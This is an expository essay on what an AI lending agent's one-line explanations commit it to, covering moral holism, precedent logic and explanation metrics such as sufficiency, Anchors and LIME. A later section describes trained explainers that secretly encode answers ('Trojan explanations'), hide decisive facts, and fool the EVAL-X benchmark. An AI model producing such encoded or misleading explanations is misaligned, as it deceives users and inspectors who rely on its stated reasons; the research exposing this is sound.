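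| Enabler | Allows a favourer to count | I did not make my promise under duress |
| Defeater | Stops a favourer from counting | The funny remark would also be offensive |
| Intensifier | Makes a favourer stronger | I am the only other person around |
| Attenuator | Makes a favourer weaker | Her trouble is all her own fault |

In the lending agent, income is a favourer: it is a reason to approve the loan. A clean record enables that reason, and a past default defeats it. Intensifiers play no role, because the agent can only approve or refuse. If it also set interest rates, ten years in the same job might intensify the reason that income provides.

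Dancy writes that "in the absence of" an enabler, the favourer would give no reason to act. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, points out that this phrase is ambiguous. If I don't mention that I am able to keep my promise, the promise is still a reason to act. It stops being one only if I am *not* able to keep it. Similarly, the printed line is still true even though it omits the clean record. But a reader who doesn't know about the enabler cannot tell when the income will stop counting.

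The agent's policy doesn't determine which fact is the favourer and which is the enabler. An income makes no difference to someone with a past default, and a clean record makes none to someone without an income, so we could equally call the clean record the favourer and the income the enabler. The labels reflect how a lender would talk about the decision. Vorobej argues for a simpler division, in which enablers, intensifiers and attenuators are either favourers themselves or facts that alter the support a favourer gives.

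### Does a reason have to be general?

Dancy developed his view largely against R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgements are *universalizable*. This means that someone who makes a moral judgement about one case is committed to the same judgement about any case that is exactly like it, or like it in the relevant respects. *Freedom and reason* (Hare, 1963) presents this as a thesis of logic from which no particular moral conclusion follows.

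Hare's best-known illustration is about debt, and Lemasters goes through it in detail in *Hare on Universalizability*. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors jailed. If B says that he ought to have A jailed, he must accept that C ought to have *him* jailed. He is unwilling to accept that, so he has to withdraw the judgement about A or find a relevant difference between the cases. "But I'm B" isn't a relevant difference, because the difference has to be a property that B would also count if somebody else had it. Only a fanatic about debt, who is willing to go to jail for the principle, can keep the original judgement.

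Alasdair MacIntyre objected to the thesis that a moral judgement about one case must apply to all similar cases. He argued that people make moral judgements without holding that everyone ought to do the same. A pacifist, for example, may think he ought to stay out of a war yet refuse to condemn responsible people who fight. Don Locke objected that the thesis is trivial because it means only that cases are alike unless they are different.

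Locke's complaint seems the more serious one for anyone trying to learn a policy from an explanation. The lending agent meets Hare's requirement automatically, because two applicants with the same four answers always get the same decision. But knowing this doesn't help the successful applicant predict the decision for her neighbour, who has a past default. She would need to know which respects are relevant, and Hare's thesis doesn't specify them.

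In *Moral Argument*, Bennett describes a more demanding commitment. Someone who calls an act wrong should be able to say why, and the typical answer has the form "because what he did was A, and all A actions are wrong". The listener can then look for an act that is A but not wrong. If the applicant tested "because you have a steady income" this way, the neighbour would be a counterexample, because he has one too and the agent refused him.

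A defender of general reasons can respond by adding conditions. On this view, the real reason for the approval was the income *together with* the clean record, and this "whole reason" has the same effect in every case. Dancy replies that the longer statement guarantees that it contains a reason. For example, the fact that I made a promise freely ensures that the promise counts, but only the promise favours keeping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) attributes to A. W. Price another worry, that reasons made of many facts would seldom recur across cases.

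Dancy may be right about how people use the word "reason". But the whole reason is more useful for predicting what the lending agent will do, because everyone with both an income and a clean record gets a loan, and not everyone with an income does.

Dancy also draws the stronger conclusion from holism that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles, a view called *moral particularism*. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge answer that reasons can vary from case to case in a perfectly regular way. The lending agent shows that they are right, since its treatment of income is fully holistic and yet its entire policy fits on one line. Dancy has called any principles that survived holism "cosmic accidents". That description hardly applies to a rule the agent's designer wrote, though it might apply to one that happened to fit a trained network.

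### Reasons that hold by default

A reason can also be general in a more modest sense, as a *default reason*, which counts unless something about the case stops it. "Pain is bad" can be a general truth even if some pain isn't bad, as long as only the exceptions need explaining.

Philosophers have tried to make this precise in several ways. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as containing a hidden clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little read it as a claim about privileged conditions, which don't hold when, for example, the players of a game enjoy deceiving one another. Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to *generics* such as "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", which people accept even though it has far more exceptions than "mosquitoes have wings".

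A default can be true and still rarely hold, as Thakral's comparison suggests. Vayrynen (2004) argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that if defaults rest on what is normal, they have no definite degree of generality, and how often they hold depends on how things are distributed in the world. "An income counts towards approval, other things equal" would be just as true of the lending agent if nine in ten applicants had defaulted on a loan, but it would then be a poor guide to what the agent usually does.

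When a reason counts by default, whoever departs from it owes an explanation. Someone who approves one applicant because of her income and refuses another who also has an income should be able to say what was different. A generalist may want the difference stated as a principle, while a particularist may accept any reason that distinguishes the two cases.

The philosopher and logician John Horty showed that defaults, which are rules with exceptions, can also produce the behaviour Dancy describes. *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) builds a theory of reasons on *default logic*, a formal system for such rules, and applies it to Dancy's argument. In this system, one consideration can *undercut* another, removing its force without outweighing it. In the example of the colour-reversing drug, a default lets us infer "is red" from "looks red", and the fact about the drug switches that default off. The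 same rules can therefore generate different reasons in different cases.

### Precedent as a ranking of reasons

Horty's later work examines what a decision with a stated reason commits people to in the common law, where courts develop the law through their decisions, and earlier decisions, or *precedents*, constrain later ones. *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an example about a family. Jo lets Emma stay up to watch television because she is nine. The next night Jack refuses Max, who is twelve, because he hasn't finished his homework. Emma had finished hers. If Jo's reason created a strict rule that children of nine or over may stay up, Jack has broken it. Most legal theorists would let him *distinguish* the two cases by pointing to the homework.

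But Jo's rule doesn't constrain Jack if he may alter it whenever he likes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on A. W. B. Simpson, proposed two limits. Jack may only narrow the rule, and the narrower rule must still give the original result for Emma. He can therefore add "unless they have not finished their homework" but not "if they have finished their dinner", because Emma hadn't finished hers.

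Horty's *reason model* replaces the rule with a ranking. Jo lets Emma stay up because of her age, and so ranks that reason above the opposing ones in Emma's case, such as the unfinished dinner. Later decisions can go either way as long as they don't contradict this ranking. Horty proves that this requirement is equivalent to Raz's two conditions.

The formal version is short. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a precedent as a triple (s, X, x). Here s is the set of *factors* present, each of which favours one side, x is the outcome, and X is the reason, made up of some of the factors in s that favour x. The decision ranks X above all the factors in s that oppose x. A precedent then settles a later case in favour of x if

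1. the later case contains every factor in X, and
2. every factor opposing x in the later case was already present in s.

A court that decided such a case the other way would have to rank some of the opposing factors above X. Under the precedent, X already outranks all of them, so the two decisions would contradict each other.

### One loan as a precedent

Suppose that a man applies to the lending agent with a steady income, a guarantor and existing debt, but no past default. The agent approves him "because you have a steady income". Let income and a guarantor be factors in favour of approval, and let debt and a past default be factors against it. Then:

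- s = {income, guarantor, debt}
- X = {income}
- x = approve

The only opposing factor is his debt, so by approving him the agent ranked income above debt. The applicant from the first section has an income, no debt, no past default and no guarantor. She has the income that the agent gave as its reason, and nothing counts against her that did not count against him, so the precedent requires the agent to approve her too. Her lack of a guarantor doesn't matter, because the agent did not cite his guarantor as a reason. The neighbour has a past default, a new opposing factor that the agent has not yet ranked against income, so the agent may approve or refuse him.

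The same approval can be read in other ways. On the *a fortiori* reading, a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong in every respect, whatever reason the decision-maker gave. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) defines the strict reading, on which a precedent binds wherever its reason applies. The table compares these readings with the agent's actual policy, counting the man's own case.

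| Reading | Who must get a loan | Cases out of 16 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fortiori | People with an income, a guarantor and no past default | 2 | Approves both |
| Reason model | People with an income and no past default | 4 | Approves all four |
| Strict rule | People with an income | 8 | Approves five and refuses three |

In this example, giving the reason doubles the number of cases that the decision settles, from two to four. Treating the reason as a strict rule doubles the number again, to eight, but three of those eight predictions are wrong.

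The neighbour applies next, and the agent refuses him "because you have a past default", which ranks a past default above an income. The agent must now refuse anyone who has a past default and no guarantor, which settles four more cases. Eight cases are still open. In four of them the applicant has both a past default and a guarantor, and in the other four the applicant has neither an income nor a past default.

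These results depend on the choice of factors. The example treats having no guarantor as the absence of a favourable factor. If it counted as a factor *against* approval, the first applicant would have an opposing factor that the man lacked, and his precedent would no longer cover her. The reason model would then settle only the two cases that the a fortiori reading settles. Prakken examines this difference between absent and negated factors in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. Someone reading a one-line explanation will rarely know which treatment the agent's designers intended.

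The model is a compromise between Dancy and his opponents. Each decision ranks its reasons only against the considerations present in that case, so a later case with a new opposing factor can always be decided either way. But each factor always favours the same side, which a thorough holist would deny. A lender that also ran a hardship fund might count an income in favour of people applying for loans but against people applying to the fund, and the model could represent this only by splitting income into two factors.

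### Agents with no duty of consistency

Courts accept a duty to respect earlier decisions. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, an earlier paper by Horty, justifies this as social coordination, in which courts build a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece. The lending agent has accepted no such duty and has no other judges to coordinate with.

A lending agent that applies the same rule every time can still give reasons that conflict. Its decisions satisfy the a fortiori constraint, because favourable facts never hurt an applicant. But suppose a woman has an income, a guarantor, existing debt and a past default. The agent refuses her "because you have a past default". This is true, as she would have got the loan with a clean record. As a precedent, however, the refusal implies that a past default outweighs an income and a guarantor combined, which would require the agent to refuse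 everyone with a past default. In fact it approves those who have a guarantor and no debt.

A court that did this would have contradicted its own precedent. It could not distinguish the later cases, because they contain no factor in favour of approval that the woman's case lacked. The agent, however, has only followed its rule. The discrepancy arises because a but-for cause is a factor whose absence would have changed one decision, while Horty's model treats a reason as strong enough to outweigh everything on the other side. Her past default was not strong enough by itself, and the agent refused her only because she had debt as well.

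Even courts don't always keep a consistent record. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which the plaintiff wins one case, and the defendant then wins another in which the defence was weaker. A third case can then fall under both precedents, which require opposite outcomes. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, generalises the reason model to handle such records. That version may suit AI agents better, because true one-line reasons easily conflict.

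So the reason model seems to be a good standard for what an agent's reasons should commit it to, but an unreliable way to predict an agent that wasn't designed or trained to meet that standard. If a later decision breaks the apparent commitment, the agent's policy may have changed, or the original reason may have left something out. A bank could take on the duty itself by checking the reasons its agent prints against the agent's other decisions. In the woman's case, the check would lead the bank to print "because you have a past default and existing debt". That reason commits the agent to refusing everyone who has both, which it does.

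## Measuring how far a partial explanation holds

A bank that checks its agent's printed reasons against the agent's other decisions will find that many of the reasons hold only some of the time. For example, the agent gives "because you have a steady income" as a reason for approval, but it approves only five of the eight possible applicants who have a steady income. Researchers have proposed several ways to score such a reason, and they disagree about what to count.

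### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to a listener. Let K be the set of situations that she considers possible. A fact A, or a combination of facts, explains an outcome to her if

1. the outcome occurs in every situation in K, so she takes it as established,
2. A is a cause of the outcome in every situation in K where A is true,
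3. no part of A meets the second condition alone, and
4. A is true in some situations in K and false in others, so it is news to her.

The definition of a cause used here is broader than but-for causation. If two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest and either match alone would burn it down, each match is a cause of the fire, even though the forest would have burned without it.

Suppose a colleague at the bank knows the lending agent's rule and that the agent approved someone, but hasn't seen the application. For her, K contains the seven approved cases. "The applicant has a steady income and no past default" meets all four conditions. "A steady income" alone fails the second, because one of the seven is an applicant with a steady income, a past default, a guarantor and no debt. The agent approves that applicant because of the guarantor and the lack of debt, not the income.

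The applicant knows her own file but not the rule. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear about his job. Their general definition therefore lets an explanation include information about causal rules as well as facts. It still doesn't quite cover the applicant, because the fourth condition requires the cited fact to be new to her, and she already knows that she has an income. But the asbestos example suggests that her printed line should be read as information about the rule.

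### Goodness and explanatory power

Few everyday explanations meet the second condition in full. Victoria has a suntan, and people would normally accept that she got it on holiday in the Canary Islands. But it may have been cloudy there, and she may have gone to a tanning salon. Only "she went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" is a complete explanation. Halpern and Pearl call the holiday alone a partial explanation and measure its *goodness*:

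goodness = Pr( A is a cause of the outcome | A is true and the outcome occurred ).

If the listener is 90 per cent sure that it was sunny, given the tan and the trip, the holiday has a goodness of 0.9. For the colleague at the bank, if all sixteen cases were equally likely to begin with, "a steady income" has a goodness of 4/5, because it is a cause of approval for four of the five approved applicants who have one.

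A reason can have high goodness and still be a poor basis for expecting the outcome. The presence of oxygen is an excellent partial explanation of a forest fire, for someone who was not quite certain there was any, but nobody would predict a fire from it. Halpern and Pearl therefore add *explanatory power*, which uses the listener's probabilities from before she learned of the outcome:

explanatory power = Pr( the outcome occurs and A is a cause of it | A is true ).

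For "a steady income" this is 4/8. Gärdenfors had proposed a simpler measure, the probability of the outcome given A, which is 5/8. His measure includes the approved applicant with a past default, even though her income had nothing to do with her approval. Halpern and Pearl object that Gärdenfors's measure does not distinguish correlation from causation. It gives a falling barometer high power to explain rain, while theirs gives it none, because pushing the needle up would not stop the rain.

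### Consistency, sufficiency and coverage

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose measures that need no theory of causes. Let f(x) be the agent's decision in case x and e(x) the explanation that it gives there. Draw another case x′ from the population in which people will use the agent. Then

consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

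sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) is true of x′ ).

Their example is a program that names the habitat in a landscape photograph. It labels one picture "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency depends on whether the other pictures with that explanation also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency depends on whether pictures that contain a zebra get that label, including any the program explains differently, such as with "contains a baobab tree". Averaging over all cases gives an overall score for the system.

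Suppose the lending agent prints "because you have a steady income" for the four kinds of applicant with an income and a clean record, and gives everyone else a different reason. This explanation has a consistency of 4/4 but a sufficiency of 5/8. The neighbour also has an income, but the agent refuses him and cites his past default. His case therefore lowers the explanation's sufficiency without affecting its consistency. Sufficiency seems more relevant to the applicant, who can see whether her neighbour has an income but not what the agent printed for him.

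To compute sufficiency, we must know which other cases an explanation fits. Dasgupta and colleagues call an explanation an *explicitly scoped rule* if it describes a region of cases and anyone can easily check whether a case lies inside it. They include in this category the paths of a decision tree, highlighted words in a text, and anchors, which are rules that fit the case being explained and nearly always go with the same decision. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines a rule's *precision* as the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision as the case being explained. Precision equals sufficiency when both use the same population. The method in *Anchors* looks for rules whose precision reaches a threshold, usually 0.95, and picks the one with the largest *coverage*, the share of all cases that fit the rule.

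The table gives these measures for several true statements about the applicant, assuming all sixteen cases are equally likely. A dash marks a statement that Halpern and Pearl's conditions exclude.

| Stated reason for the approval | Sufficiency | Coverage | Goodness | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/16 | 16/16 | – | – |
| A steady income | 5/8 | 8/16 | 4/5 | 4/8 |
| No existing debt | 5/8 | 8/16 | 4/5 | 4/8 |
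| A steady income and no past default | 4/4 | 4/16 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| All four facts about her | 1/1 | 1/16 | – | – |

"No existing debt" scores the same as "a steady income", although debt makes no difference to the decision on this applicant. Being free of debt is a cause of approval for four of the five approved applicants without debt, all except her. All four measures are averages, so a good score does not show that the reason counted in a particular case. The bank has to check that separately, for instance by changing the fact and running the agent again.

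### The same sentence in different populations

In practice the sixteen cases won't be equally common. Suppose that only a tenth of applicants with an income have a past default, and that debt and guarantors are still independent and evenly split. The agent approves everyone with an income and a clean record, and a quarter of those with an income and a past default. The sufficiency of "a steady income" is then

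0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.925.

If nine tenths of the applicants with an income had a past default, the sufficiency would be 0.325. The same sentence about the same agent can therefore be a good guide in one population and a bad guide in another. It reaches the 0.95 threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues use only if at most one in fifteen applicants with an income has a past default. "A steady income and no past default" has a sufficiency of 1 in any population.

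Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also randomly divided a standard set of census records into two populations, assigning each low earner to the first with 75 per cent probability and each high earner to the second with the same probability. They compared four explanation methods on a model that predicts income, and found that Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885). They advise against using an explanation method before checking it on the people it will serve.

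The choice of population matters especially when an outcome is rare. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, consider a program that looks for tumours in brain scans. Very few people in the general population have one, so most scans that share any given pixel show no tumour, and that pixel alone can score well as an explanation of "no tumour". They recommend measuring on patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring scores very close to 1. A good explanation must then include pixels from all the likely sites. A lender that approves 99 per cent of applicants has the same problem, since most true statements about an approved applicant would have high sufficiency.

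Another option is to measure sufficiency on cases close to the one in question. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) uses populations in which a case becomes less likely with every fact on which it differs from the original, at a rate the user chooses. If each fact has a one-in-ten chance of differing from the applicant's, "a steady income" has a sufficiency of 0.909 and "no existing debt" 0.829. The share of approvals is already 0.827 with no stated reason, so the measure correctly shows that being free of debt adds almost nothing on cases like hers. However, it barely reflects people unlike her, such as those with a guarantor and a past default.

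The right population depends on the purpose. The applicant may want to know about people like herself, while an inspector may care mainly about people with a past default. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless whoever reports it also names the population.

### What one missing condition does

*Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) gives an example in which every part of a reason matters. Yvette is driving to a holiday on the far side of a toll road. She needs either cash for the toll or an expensive weekly pass, and she has neither. Her planning program tells her to drive to a cash machine, withdraw money, drive to the toll gate, pay and go on.

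"You are on the wrong side of the toll road" is true, and the plan would work for anyone there, but it doesn't explain why she should not drive straight to the gate. The explanation must also say that she has no pass and no cash. Suppose half of drivers have a pass, half have cash, and the two are independent. Then her position alone has a sufficiency of 1/4 as a reason for driving to the cash machine. Adding "you have no pass" raises it to 1/2, and also adding "you have no cash" raises it to 1.

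Selvey and colleagues require an explanation to guarantee the decision and to contain no fact that could be dropped. To find one, they start with every fact about the situation and remove the facts one at a time. They put a fact back if some way of filling it in would change the decision. For the loan applicant, this removes debt and the guarantor and leaves "a steady income and no past default".

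Explaining a whole plan can take more conditions than explaining its first step. In one version of the example, the program's plan is for Yvette to drive to the cash machine, then withdraw cash if it is sunny when she arrives and otherwise buy a pass online. An explanation of the whole plan has to include the weather, even though it isn't needed to explain why she should drive to the machine. A strange condition like this can also alert people to something a network has learned by accident, which they would miss if the explanation left out conditions for brevity.

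### Accuracy, breadth and length

An explanation may need many conditions to guarantee a decision. In a loan example from Koriche and colleagues, an applicant must meet six conditions to be guaranteed approval, covering account age, citizenship, income, debt-to-income ratio, credit history and time in work. Of the applicants who meet just the two conditions on income and debt ratio, whether or not they meet the others, 98 per cent are approved. Koriche and colleagues prefer the shorter explanation because people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, and can reason about only four or five that interact. Their method fixes the number of conditions and then minimises the error.

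Adding conditions to a rule also reduces the number of cases it applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues computed two anchors for one person in the census records, whom a model predicted to earn at most $50,000. With a precision threshold of 0.5, the rule applied to 7,438 of the test records and held for 95 per cent of them. With a threshold of 0.95, it held for 98 per cent of the records it applied to, but there were only 1,690 of these, more than three quarters fewer. The stricter rule seems less useful to someone who wants a general idea of the model, though it may be better for someone who will act on the rule.

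Anchors are least useful for borderline cases. Ribeiro and colleagues show a prediction so close to the model's decision boundary that the anchor needs nine of the person's twelve recorded facts. A reader learns little from this anchor except that the case is borderline.

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) take a stricter view of accuracy in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. They argue that if an explanation fits both an approved and a declined loan application, it gives no insight into why the bank declined one of them. The applicant's printed line fails this test, but the test seems too harsh because the line still answers some contrastive questions about her approval. Izza and colleagues accept explanations with exceptions if the method can establish how often the explanations fail, and they show how to compute this for decision trees and several other kinds of model.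 They mainly object to methods that offer no such guarantee.

### Explanations with no stated scope

LIME fits a simple model near the case being explained and produces a list of weights, but it doesn't show how far from that case the weights apply. Ribeiro and colleagues, who also created LIME, illustrate the problem with a program that judges whether a film review is positive. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies this weight to a review containing "not good" will mispredict the program's judgment. The anchor for the same sentence is the rule that reviews containing both "not" and "bad" are positive, so the reader knows it doesn't apply if either word is missing.

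One test used simulated readers, which are programs that apply an explanation to new cases. The model being explained was a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. A simulated reader that applied LIME's weights to everyone was right 65.7 per cent of the time. One that used anchors, which state the cases they apply to, was right 93.4 per cent of the time, but an average anchor covered only 1.1 per cent of cases.

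Sufficiency is undefined for an explanation with no stated scope, so Dasgupta and colleagues measure only the consistency of LIME and SHAP. People can test an explanation only if it applies to more than one case they can observe, so even consistency can be impossible to check when every case gets a different explanation. They prove that two explanation systems can agree on every finite sample even though one has perfect scores and the other scores 0.5. In one of their tests, a system "explained" each film review by highlighting all of its words. This system has perfect consistency and sufficiency by definition, but the estimates of both were 0 because no review occurred twice. SHAP also has perfect consistency by proof, yet its estimated consistency on the census records was only 0.02. Coarse rounding made explanations repeat and raised the estimate to 0.95.

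The lending agent's printed line also leaves its scope unclear. The bank could fix this with a few more words, such as "we approve 92.5 per cent of applicants who have a steady income". A customer could then use the line sensibly, and an inspector could check it.

### Perfect scores for useless explanations

A full description of the case always has perfect sufficiency. Ribeiro et al. and Selvey et al. both acknowledge this and call such an explanation of little use. Requiring that an explanation have high coverage, or that none of its facts can be dropped, excludes the full description.

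Codes are harder to exclude. Suppose the lending agent highlights the income box on the form of everyone it approves and the debt box on the form of everyone it refuses. Anyone who learns the code can read the decision from the highlighting, so consistency is perfect, even though the highlighted box may have nothing to do with the decision. This particular code can be detected by measuring sufficiency, which averages 0.58 over all sixteen cases, barely above the 0.51 for a blank slip.

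Trained systems can develop codes like this without anyone intending it. Jethani and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, study pairs of networks in which one selects some of the inputs and the other predicts the answer from that selection. They prove that when there are at least as many inputs as possible answers, the first network can signal the answer through its choice of a single input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such results *Trojan explanations* and admit that their formal definition of a faithful explanation does not rule them out.

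The same training can hide a fact that the decision depends on. For example, a lender might consider income for residents and a guarantor for newcomers. Highlighting income already reveals that the applicant is a resident, so a system rewarded for short highlights will leave residence out. *Hide&Seek* (2026) calls such facts "switch features".

Tests designed to catch codes can also fail. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an attempt to fool one set of metrics, EVAL-X, by highlighting words in film reviews so that they encoded the model's prediction. With only ten words per review, the highlights scored 83.7 per cent accuracy, high enough that the metrics did not flag them. A low score can therefore show that an explanation is bad, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is good, so someone also has to read the explanation and check whether its plain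 meaning is true.

### The same outputs from a different process

Dasgupta and colleagues write that explanations should accurately reflect a model's inner workings, but their formulas use only the model's decisions. Two programs could implement the same lending policy differently. One checks income and past default first, and approves at once if both are favourable. The other does the same with the guarantor and debt. For an applicant with four favourable answers, the first program never checks the guarantor and the second never checks the income. "A steady income and no past default" has a sufficiency of 1 for both programs, but it describes only what the first one did.

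A causal model that includes the intermediate steps can capture the difference. In a well-known example that Chockler and Halpern use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Each throw has a sufficiency of 1, because the bottle shatters whenever either child throws. Chockler and Halpern also measure how often a fact is part of a cause of the outcome when both are present. If all four combinations of throwing and not throwing are equally likely, Suzy's throw scores 1 on this measure and Billy's scores 1/2, because his rock breaks the bottle only when she doesn't throw. But the calculation requires knowing whose rock hit the bottle, and someone who can only query a model from outside has no equivalent information.

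This objection matters little to someone who only wants to predict the agent, since both lending programs make the same decision in all sixteen cases. It matters more to an engineer, because if the register of guarantors went offline, the first program would still approve the applicant with four favourable answers, while the second would stop at its first step.

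## How a true explanation can mislead

Whether "because you have a steady income" is sufficient and good depends only on its literal meaning, but people usually infer more from it. An applicant may conclude that the lending agent lends to everyone with an income, or that it lends to nobody without one, and both conclusions are wrong.

### False, incomplete and misleading explanations

An explanation is false if the fact it cites did not help cause the decision. "Because you have no debt" would be false for the approved applicant, since the agent would have approved her with debt too. An explanation is *misleading* if it leaves the listener with worse expectations about the agent than no explanation would. A partial explanation need not mislead. "A steady income was one of the things you needed" is unlikely to mislead anyone, because it makes clear that she needed other things too.

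Whether the explanation "because you have a steady income" misleads depends on which cases the reader uses it to predict. A reader who takes income to be the whole rule will be wrong about five of the sixteen possible cases, because the agent refuses three kinds of applicant with a steady income and approves two without one. That is still better than expecting the agent to refuse everybody, which is wrong in seven cases. But among the eight cases with a past default, the income rule is wrong in four, while always expecting a refusal is wrong in only two. So the explanation could help a reader who is curious about applicants in general but mislead an inspector concerned with past defaults.

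A false explanation can also lead people to mostly accurate predictions. "We approve people with an income and no past default, and nobody else" is false, but someone who believes it will predict thirteen of the sixteen cases correctly.

### Why listeners infer more than the speaker says

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people interpret one another by assuming that speakers are cooperative and follow certain maxims, such as giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Listeners therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Grice called these conclusions *conversational implicatures*. If a clerk says that some of the forms have arrived, people assume that others have not.

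The same reasoning leads a listener from one stated reason to two false beliefs about the lending agent. The first is that an income is enough by itself, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned anything else the applicant needed. The second is that nobody can get a loan without an income, because the speaker would have mentioned any other way to qualify. The second inference is weaker, since someone explaining one approval has little reason to describe how other people qualify.

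In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested whether people draw conclusions like the first one. In one scenario, two billiard balls hit a third, which rolls through a gate. Each of the two must first get past a blocker, which lets one through 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Sometimes the third ball needs both hits, and sometimes either is enough. People had to cite one ball as the cause. When both hits were necessary, 87 per cent chose the ball less likely to get past the blocker, compared with 33 per cent when either hit was enough. These figures include a second scenario, in which two employees set off a motion detector although their boss had told one of them to stay away.

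The participants then read somebody else's explanation without seeing which set-up it described. On a scale from 0 (either cause was enough) to 100 (both were necessary), they averaged 74 if the explanation cited the unusual cause and 27 if it cited the usual one. The first average is close to 72.5, the answer that follows from probability theory for someone who knows how people choose explanations (0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725). However, all 143 participants had passed checks that they understood the scenario, which about a third of the original group failed, and they had only two possibilities to choose between, far fewer than someone reading a bank's letter has.

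The approved applicant needed both her income and her clean record. If few applicants have a steady income, people who read the printed line about her income will probably suspect, correctly, that she needed something else. If nearly all applicants have one, readers will probably conclude, wrongly, that her income was enough by itself. A person would probably avoid this by citing the clean record instead, but a program that always prints the first relevant fact on its list would not.

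A speaker may also leave out a fact because the listener already knows it. In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people a map on which Alice leads her friend Bob to a shop by an unexpected route. The participants chose which facts Alice should mention when Bob asks why, such as that she needs cash or that a parade has closed the main street. They almost never chose facts that Bob already knew. A mathematical model of their choices fitted much better when it included a social penalty for telling him things he already knew (r² = 0.88, against 0.51 without it). So an applicant who reads only about her income can't tell whether her clean record was irrelevant or the bank thought it too obvious to mention.

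### A measure that can be negative

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build a theory of good explanations on this kind of reasoning. Bob asks why something happened, and Alice, who knows, answers him. He considers several situations possible, gives each a probability, and has a decision to make whose payoff depends on which situation is real. The theory has four parts:

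1. A *literal listener* takes "E because C" to mean that C was a cause of E. He discards the situations in which it was not and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.
2. The speaker works out what a literal listener would do after each possible answer. She tends to choose the answer that gives him the highest payoff, less the cost of saying it.
3. A *pragmatic listener* asks why the speaker chose this answer over the others. He multiplies the prior probability of each situation by the probability that she would give this answer in it, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
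4. The *goodness* of an explanation is the pragmatic listener's expected payoff after hearing it, minus his expected payoff if he had heard nothing. Both payoffs are for the situation that is in fact real.

Goodness is zero if Alice's explanation makes no difference to how well he does, and negative if it makes him do worse. Negative goodness is close to the definition of "misleading" above, but with payoffs in place of predictions. Halpern and Pearl's measure of the same name is a probability, so it can't be negative.

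Bob often benefits from drawing conclusions from what Alice leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, Bob arrives late to meet a punctual friend, Charlie, who is cross. Bob wonders whether Charlie is also cross that Bob forgot his birthday. Alice has time to name only one cause and says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that, but he can now infer that the birthday was not a cause, because she would have mentioned it instead. He therefore apologises for being late.

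### The thatched roof

In another example, a thatched house catches fire during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. The third is correct. Bob is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. Replacing it has a payoff of 0 in every case, while keeping it has a payoff of 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise.

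Alice can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". Each answer rules out one of the four possibilities, so they are equally informative, but only the first helps Bob with his decision.

Harding and colleagues do not calculate goodness for this example, but we can calculate it from their formulas if we make an assumption about how reliably Bob acts on his beliefs. Let v be the payoff he expects from keeping the roof, and suppose he replaces it with probability 1/(1 + eᵛ), so he usually takes the better option. Suppose also that he expects Alice to pick whichever answer is more useful to him. Before she answers, v = (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5.

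| What Bob hears | What he still thinks possible | v | Chance that he replaces the roof | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | −0.5 | 0.62 | – |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | Only thatch matters, both needed, or either enough | −1 | 0.73 | +0.11 |
| "Because there was a drought" | Only drought matters | +1 | 0.27 | −0.35 |

The drought was a cause of the fire, but hearing about it leaves Bob much worse off than hearing nothing. He reasons that Alice would have mentioned the thatch if it had mattered at all, so he probably keeps a dangerous roof. A literal listener would have lost only about 0.04, so nearly all of the harm comes from Bob's belief that Alice chose her answer with his roof in mind. The exact figures depend on the assumption about how Bob acts. If he always chose the option with the higher expected payoff, he would replace the roof after either answer,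 and both answers would have a goodness of zero.

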